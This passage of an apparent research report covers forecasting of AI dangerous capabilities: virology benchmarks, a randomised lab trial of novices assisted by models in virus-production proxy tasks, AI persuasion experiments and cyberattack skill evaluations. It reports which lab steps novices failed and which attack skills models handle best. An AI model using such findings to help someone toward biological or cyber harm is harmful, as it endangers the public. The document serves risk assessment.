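In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to forecast the biological abilities of language models. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the superforecasters had strong records in forecasting tournaments. For one question, participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists that had taken the VCT.

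Most survey respondents expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also gained a second capability, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

The forecasters were therefore at least five years too late. Respondents to AI Digest's survey made a much smaller error when they underestimated one year's gain on Cybench. One possible reason is that the biologists judged the test by how hard it is for people. A virologist takes years to learn to troubleshoot experiments, mostly through practice. But the VCT tests that skill through questions with an answer key, and a model trained on a vast amount of scientific text can do well on them without having run an experiment.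 On the 2018 checklist, answering written questions looks far more promising than laboratory work.

The experts were wrong about when a model would reach a certain test score. That doesn't show they were also wrong about when a model would be useful in a laboratory, or about how such a score would change the risk of an epidemic, which were separate questions in the study.

### Which questions still separate the models

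Models have also overtaken experts on biology tests other than the VCT. Epoch AI found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Once a test is saturated, the answers to individual questions can be more informative than the total score about what has changed between model generations.

Item response theory comes from the testing of people. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains, it estimates each test-taker's ability together with the difficulty and informativeness of each question. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

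P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability (and has nothing to do with the research productivity that the same letter stood for earlier), b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Take two models with θ = 1 and θ = 2, and three questions that all have a = 2:

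| Question | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1) | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Well matched (b = 1.5) | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Very hard (b = 4) | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Only the middle question reliably separates the two models. A question can also be uninformative if a is small. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, the models would have 47.5% and 52.5% chances of answering correctly. If a is negative, better models do worse on the question, which may mean that the answer key is wrong.

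Researchers fit the formula by recording which models answered which questions correctly and finding the values of θ, a and b that make those results most likely. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Results from two tests are therefore comparable only if some models or questions appear in both.

METR's time horizon uses the same curve, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. METR bases difficulty on the time people need, while item response theory estimates it from the models' answers. Estimating it from answers suits questions like those in the VCT, where difficulty for humans was a poor guide to difficulty for models. But refusals can distort the estimates, as they distorted scores on Cybench. On a related test about dangerous human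 pathogens, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make the questions look harder than they are.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the method for the research organisation RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They examined dual-use benchmarks, which test knowledge that could be used in medicine or to cause harm, to find out what AI can do that it couldn't do before. Many of the tasks are no longer informative, but a harder set still separates the models, and the recent gains are concentrated there.

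A total score can hide such gains. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every recent model answers the same 80 correctly. If an older model answers two of the other 20 and a newer one answers twelve, the total rises only from 82% to 92%, although the newer model answers six times as many of the hard questions.

The RAND result is evidence that models' gains have not come only from the remaining easy questions. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", but item response theory can't test that relevance because it uses only the record of which questions each test-taker answered correctly.

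### A trial at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured practical help directly. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and involved either at most ten people or much shorter tasks.

The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the biosecurity filters switched off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no protocols and no human guidance. The scientists who judged the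 samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had registered the main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the rates for individual tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
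| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row corresponds to five people without the models and four with them. The benefit was clearest in growing cells, where the group with the models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Even there, the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but one significant result among several comparisons is not strong evidence.

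Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a more sensitive estimate of the average benefit. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear.

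### What the interval allows

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a success rate about a quarter lower, no effect, or a success rate more than two and a half times as high. It probably rules out a fivefold increase on a typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the raw ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the identical upper ends are a coincidence). Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by that interval gives a range of about 1.6% to 17%.

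The trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would require roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as took part. The planners had expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough.

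The results for partial progress favoured the models more clearly. The group with access to them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. However, these 21 results are not independent, since a person who gets further on a task has also completed its earlier steps.

### Forecasts that missed in the other direction

The trial also had forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would finish the core tasks:

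| Forecasters (median) | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

This time the forecasts were too high. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the group with the models would have succeeded, instead of four. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without help. Their ratio of 1.3 is the lowest in the table and close to the statistical model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks.

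The trial is much stronger evidence against the expected success rates than against the expected ratios. Even the expected overall ratio of 2.3 is within the interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have helped about as much as the median forecaster thought, although the tasks were harder for novices than most forecasters had expected.

Experts had therefore underestimated models on a written test and overestimated their value in the laboratory. The VCT results had been public for months when the second survey began, after August 2025, so some participants may have overcorrected. As in the 2021 contest, expecting faster AI progress in general would have improved one forecast and worsened another.

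### Unskilled hands, bad advice or poor prompting?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the tests overstate how much the models help in practice. In a VCT question, an expert has already described the problem in technical language, whereas a novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice what matters, put it into words and recognise a bad answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. Between the second and the eighth week, participants who had the models also became less convinced that the models were helping.

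Zhang, Knight and colleagues also studied novices using models from around mid-2025, but on written and computer-based tasks. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory, the best estimate is that similar models helped novices 1.4-fold. Old models and clumsy prompting can't easily explain this difference, since both studies had them.

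The two ratios exaggerate the contrast, though. Because 55% of the internet group could already grow cells, even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.8. The written results also depend heavily on ten people, who did the multiple-choice and short-answer tasks over two months. Some participants had experience prompting or evaluating language models.

The same study supports the view that novices are bad at getting models to perform their best. On many of the tests, models alone scored higher than novices using models. On the VCT, the assisted novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. This is above the experts' 22.1% but well below the 43.8% scored by o3, one of the models the novices could use.

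Elicitation also varied widely in the laboratory. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped with troubleshooting. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use would not have been enough. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it. It may therefore understate what the same model could do months later, once users have learned more and outsiders have built better tools for it.

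*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, revises the account of what went wrong. The team reviewed the conversations and notebooks of the group that had the models, focusing on DNA assembly. The first step in assembly is choosing the pieces and method, which takes no manual skill. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Since only 12 of them succeeded, hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle.

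But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. The new count, based on what people used in their last attempt, is:

| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people made mistakes in decisions that they could have made at a computer, while 17 made those decisions correctly but still failed. The success rate at the bench rises from 21% to 41% when only people who decided correctly are counted, though they may also have been better at laboratory work. Transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. The internet group did about equally well on this task, so the models may have failed to prevent mistakes more often than they caused them.

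The VCT excludes general methods of molecular biology, including DNA assembly, the step where many participants failed. High scores on the test were therefore not direct evidence about that step, and models that outscored virologists could still give wrong advice on it. The test was misleading in this case partly because it omitted relevant written questions, apart from any hands-on skills it could not measure.

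No single explanation accounts for all the results. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work, but it was too small to show whether the models helped somewhat. The transcripts make it hard to blame the failures on a lack of manual skill alone. SecureBio, which helped build the VCT, has an interest in showing that model ability matters in the laboratory, but notebooks that record the wrong materials are fairly solid evidence.

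### Newer models, but no newer trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope better with poorly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Some newer written tests are meant to be closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the real records of 20 laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are rough because the test had only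 20 tasks and one run per agent. The criteria also follow what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a test of 100 routine tasks that uses raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from the images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because researchers select those images for publication. Raw data makes a written test more realistic, but the test still doesn't measure what a novice would do with the answer.

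Time and staff limit the number of laboratory trials more than money does. METR puts the cost of the Hong trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark (unrelated to the Gamow Labs test). The trial occupied four people for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A written test can produce a score for each new model before release, so the published record contains many test scores and only one result from this kind of laboratory work.

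METR therefore proposes running such laboratory trials about twice a year to check how the written test results should be interpreted. Adding another model to a trial would be relatively cheap, because most of the costs are fixed. A trial could then also compare old and new models directly, or compare novices with and without extensive training in using them. These comparisons would help separate explanations that the 2025 trial could not.

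After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with language models would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the analysis of the transcripts appeared, and may have kept them too close to the one result they had. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six people, so a repeat of the same size could detect a large jump but could not distinguish the slow improvement they expected from no improvement.

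## Persuasion: a capability measured by experiments on people

An answer key can't show whether a message changed somebody's mind, so persuasion has no equivalent of biology's written tests, and each measurement needs new participants. No widely used leaderboard ranks models by how well they persuade. Persuasion matters for security because people could use persuasive models to spread propaganda, influence elections or run scams.

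### How an experiment works

Participants usually begin by rating their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to talk to a persuader or to join a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect, in percentage points, is:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

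If final ratings average 58 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from chance differences. The control group is necessary because people may change their answers without any persuasion, for example after thinking about the question for longer. Researchers also adjust for the initial ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

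Comparing two models takes far more participants than showing that one is persuasive. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points after the adjustment. About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points. A study would need about 2,450 people per model to have the same chance of detecting a 1.6-point difference between two models. Researchers can compare models on a hacking benchmark with only a computer and the tasks they used before.

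### Separating targeted work from spillover

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

To measure spillover, the researchers took open models of very different sizes and gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation. None of that training aimed at persuasion, so any advantage of the larger models had to come from their more extensive general training. To measure targeted work, the researchers compared the same open models with and without training for persuasion. One method taught a model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. Another used a separate scoring model, which predicted how persuasive each possible reply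 would be and picked the best. The team also varied the prompts and the information that models received about participants:

| Change | Compared with | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in general training | Smaller models with the same conversational training | 1.83 |
| Choosing replies with the scoring model | The same open models without it | 2.32 |
| Imitating successful conversations | The same open models without it | 0.26 (not significant) |
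| Prompt to use facts and evidence | Prompt simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | No such information | 0.43 |

Both spillover and targeted work therefore made models more persuasive. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computing power, matching the gain from the scoring model would take nearly 20 times as much computing power. The scoring model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A forecaster who tracked only the largest models would miss this way of making a model more persuasive.

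The scoring model also made persuasion easier to verify, in Wei's sense. Normally a system gets feedback only after a person finishes a conversation and reports an opinion. With data from tens of thousands of conversations, the scoring model could rate a possible reply without new human feedback. Its ratings were only predictions, but using them improved results with real participants.

The separation works much less well for companies' own models, because outsiders don't know how the companies trained them. Among these models, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power was only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, which is more than the 3.19 points that the trend across all the models predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Later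 training by OpenAI presumably caused the difference, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that training aimed at persuasion or improved it by accident.

The scoring model added only about 0.63 points to the companies' models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produced more consistent replies, so choosing among them made less difference. The gain from targeted work thus depends on the model it starts from, and the 2.32 points for open models would be a poor forecast of the gain for a leading commercial model.

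More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their factual claims were inaccurate. The average combination shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and 16.0% of its claims were inaccurate. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims, and models that made more of them also got more of them wrong.

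### Debate champions and professional canvassers

AISI and the University of Oxford released a comparison with skilled people in June 2026 and later revised it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals:

| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) |
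|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after coaching was not statistically significant.

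The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). As with token limits in hacking tests, the size of the lead depends on the limits that testers set. The rules may also have slowed the human persuaders more than real life would, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

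The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as "more than 3x more effective", but the ratio is much less certain than the difference. The 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the low end of that interval and 2.3 at the high end. The interval for the lead runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The lead might not hold for larger sums of people's own money, or against a canvasser on the doorstep.

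Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The team found no remaining effect on a new donation decision. Repeated conversations might keep opinions from drifting back, but these experiments did not test that.

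The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Perhaps few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about policy for that long. The results are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade experts in text conversations like these, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect an election.

### How persuasion dropped off OpenAI's list

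Company policy also affects which capabilities get measured. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and rated each risk from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said persuasion did not fit these criteria, without specifying which it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists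 what would replace tracking: rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Critics thought OpenAI was relaxing its safeguards at the wrong time. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, argued that it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was not even among the new "research categories", which cover risks OpenAI wants to understand better before tracking them.

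An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before a model's release and less clear-cut as a danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI also has a reasonable case under its definition of severe harm, since it is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments. But if a company tracks only measurable risks, it has less reason to develop measurements for the others. The experiments with debaters and canvassers show that persuasion can be measured, although the work is slow. OpenAI says it still studies the subject, but it no longer publishes a persuasion rating with each major model.

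Because of the removal, Binksmith and colleagues also could not resolve a question in AI Digest's survey, which had asked whether OpenAI would report a high persuasion risk by the end of 2025, up from medium. Epoch AI gives the median forecast as 40%, while Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* showed 15% for the same question, and there is no way to tell which was closer. The survey's questions about the other three categories all resolved "yes", so persuasion is the only original category missing from the forecasters' record on OpenAI's ratings.

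The question depended on what a company reported as well as on what its models could do. Such questions are still vulnerable to changes in a company's framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework again in August 2026, this time after a model had neared a critical level in cybersecurity.

### Does a sparse record mean slow progress?

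The trend between the large experiments of 2025 and 2026 depends on which 2025 result is used as the baseline. In the 2025 experiment, AI models shifted opinions by 9.4 points for the average combination, 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 15.9 for the most persuasive combinations. In the 2026 experiment, the shift was about 13 points, which is a rise of about 3.5 points from the average combination but a fall of about three from the most persuasive ones.

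Neither trend means much, because the experiments differed in more than their models. The 2025 study used hundreds of issues and eight kinds of prompt. In the 2026 study, the debaters picked ten proposals that they expected to argue well, every model received the prompt to use facts, and the conversations were longer. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so researchers could compare the other models in each study with it, provided that both studies used the same version.

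Other experiments measure different outcomes. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes one that used trivia questions and predictions about future events to distinguish truthful persuasion from deception. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions. AI increased signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the team found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A rising trend in attitude experiments might therefore reveal little about AI's effect on donations, petitions or votes.

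*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no significant difference overall. But about 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive the best current model is. Format alone can make a large difference. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

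The scarcity of results is therefore weak evidence of slow progress, because it has other causes, including the cost of participants and concerns about misuse. AISI, for example, does not release most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. This precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to build a standard test.

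Forecasters can rely more on comparisons within a single randomised experiment than on levels reported by different experiments. The 2025 results suggest that ten times the computing power adds one or two points if nobody works specifically on persuasion. A forecast based only on that figure would omit the effect of changes in training, and the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points without any known increase in size.

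## Building a less biased forecast

Forecasters expected too little progress on Cybench and on the virology test, and too much on defences for image classifiers and on novices' laboratory work. Adding a fixed number of points to every forecast would therefore correct some errors and worsen others. A better procedure has to deal with the sources of error, such as gaps in what benchmarks measure. It could have six steps:

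1. List the tasks that matter from evidence about threats, before looking at which benchmarks exist.
2. Correct for the tasks that have no benchmark.
3. Use general progress in AI to fill gaps in the data on each task.
4. State the test conditions, including the elicitation and the budget.
5. Ask experts, in a structured way, what the scores mean for real attacks.
6. Write the forecast down in a form that someone can score later.

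There is some evidence for each step, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### Start from attacks, not benchmarks

A forecast that starts from existing benchmarks will have the same gaps they do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) starts from attackers instead. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident databases and expert advice, to identify seven typical attack chains, each a series of stages from gathering information about a target to achieving the attacker's goal. The team then looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that require a lot of time, effort or expertise from human attackers, and worked with outside organisations to build 50 new challenges around them.

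An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges. Its success varied widely between skills:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Most earlier tests focused on exploiting vulnerabilities, where this model did worst. It did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues describe as under-researched. A forecaster who looked only at exploitation would have underestimated the model's ability to avoid detection, the opposite of the error that the 2018 report warned about. The team suggests that avoiding detection was easier partly because it rarely required a long series of perfectly typed commands. The percentages are rough because each skill had few challenges and 18 of the 50 were variants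 of the others. They also cover only one model at one time, so they don't show which skill was improving faster.

Starting from threats still leaves some selection bias. The record of AI misuse came from known hacking groups that used Google's own model, so it omits people Google did not identify and attempts with other companies' models. The team also favoured attacks that it expected AI to help with, so tractability still affected the selection. A forecaster could avoid this by keeping every serious threat on the list and separately noting how much AI is expected to help with each one. Every challenge also ended with a hidden flag, so the benchmark left out work that a computer can't score.

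Other companies' records can fill some of the gaps. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, to classify attacks that Anthropic had investigated. If several companies used the same catalogue, forecasters could combine their records and see which methods appear in only one company's records.

The list also needs enough detail to show what a benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives an example from another field, AI research. O*NET, a database of the tasks involved in about 1,000 American jobs, describes AI research too broadly to be of much use. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very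 different times.

The same rule would help with security. "Finding vulnerabilities" covered both judging a single function and testing a whole program, and by 2025 AI was poor at the first but good at the second. A list based on human work could still be incomplete, since AI systems may reach the same goal in a different way. The ratings are also subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

Forecasters should record several features of each task on the list, because the time it takes a person explains only part of its difficulty. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Other useful features include the cost of doing the task, how quickly someone can check the result, whether an opponent responds, and whether mistakes are reversible. A feature is most helpful if people can measure it before AI can do the task. But adding features makes it easier to find patterns that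 are due to chance. With 31 benchmarks and eight features, a forecaster would have fewer than four benchmarks per feature.

### Weight the tasks that have benchmarks

The list makes it possible to calculate how well benchmarks cover each kind of task. In the earlier example of 100 security-relevant tasks, 24 of the 30 tractable tasks had a benchmark, but only 7 of the 70 hard ones did. A tractable task therefore had a 0.8 chance of having a benchmark, and a hard task a 0.1 chance. Inverse-probability weighting gives each measured task a weight of one divided by that chance:

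| | Measured tasks | Weight of each | Total weight | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 24 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 30 | 20 points |
| Hard | 7 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 70 | 5 points |

The weighted average is (30 × 20 + 70 × 5) ÷ 100 = 9.5 points a year, which equals the true average, while the plain average of the benchmarks was 16.6. In the weighted average, each hard task with a benchmark represents ten hard tasks, nine of which nobody has measured.

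The correction assumes that the forecaster has correctly estimated each task's chance of having a benchmark. If they wrongly thought that this chance was 0.2 for hard tasks, the weight of each would fall to 5 and the estimate would rise to 11.9. The correction also assumes that, within each group, the measured tasks are typical of the unmeasured ones, but benchmark builders may have picked the easiest of the hard tasks. If the 63 hard tasks without a benchmark gained only 2 points a year, the true average would be 7.6, but the weighted estimate would still be 9.5.

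Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the seven hard tasks carry 70% of the weight. A ten-point error in the measured gain of one hard task would shift the average by one point, compared with about an eighth of a point for a tractable task. By a standard formula, the 31 weighted benchmarks are about as informative as 14 equally weighted ones.

If no hard task has a benchmark, no weight can help, because there is nothing to multiply. The forecaster can still calculate bounds. The tractable tasks contribute 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to the average. If the hard tasks gain between 0 and 20 points a year, they contribute between 0 and 14 points:

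6 ≤ average gain ≤ 20

This range is wide because the benchmarks provide little information about the other tasks. Narrowing it requires either an assumption or new data. For example, if we had good reason to think that hard tasks gain at most 10 points, the upper bound would fall to 13. The upper bound of 20 is itself an assumption, and spillover from general-purpose models could make it too low.

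New data would help more, and a small amount might be enough. Researchers could pick five of the 70 hard tasks at random and build a benchmark for each. If gains on hard tasks had a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimated average gain across all 100 tasks would have a standard error of only about 0.9 points. The choice has to be random, because picking the hard tasks that are easiest to score could leave most of the bias in place.

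### Borrow evidence from general progress

Some tasks have a benchmark but only two or three published scores, which is too few for a reliable trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to combine them with data from other benchmarks. Their statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

σ is the same logistic function as in the time-horizon formula, C is the AI model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula has the same form as item response theory, but it uses a benchmark's total score instead of the answers to individual questions.

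The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. For example, if model A was tested only on old benchmarks and model B only on new ones, the scores of models tested on some of both show how much harder the new benchmarks are. The researchers used an old benchmark called WinoGrande to fix the scale's zero and unit.

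The fitted formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to new data as it appears. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each AI model. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI found that different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order, which is part of the case for a single index.

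### Predicting Cybench from general progress

A good test of the method would be to hide a security benchmark's later scores and try to predict them. Some early scores have to stay visible so that the benchmark's difficulty and slope can be estimated, since the formula requires both. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a security benchmark, but a rough version is possible with Cybench.

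Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on Cybench in 2024, and the US AI Safety Institute measured 45% for o1. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the capabilities of these models at 1.81 and 2.28. Converting the scores into log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), gives −1.55 and −0.20. The slope and difficulty of Cybench are then:

α = (1.55 − 0.20) ÷ (2.28 − 1.81) = 2.87

D = 2.28 + 0.20 ÷ 2.87 = 2.35

If the leading models gained 0.55 units in the year after o1, their capability would reach 2.83 by the end of 2025. The formula then predicts a Cybench score of 80%. The actual best score was 82%, while the median forecaster in AI Digest's survey had expected 62%.

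This is encouraging, but the test is too easy. Nobody knew the 0.55 figure at the end of 2024, because it relies on data from 2025. The estimated capabilities also rely on later scores, including some from Cybench. With the slower trend from before spring 2024, about 0.35 units a year, the prediction would have been 69%. Two scores are also a very weak basis for a curve. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved nine of the 40 tasks instead of seven, the prediction would have been 73% instead of 80%. Different teams tested the two models, probably under different conditions.

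The method has other weaknesses that matter for security:

- **New benchmarks may look too hard.** When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data say little about the true difficulty, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Forecasts for these benchmarks would then be too low.
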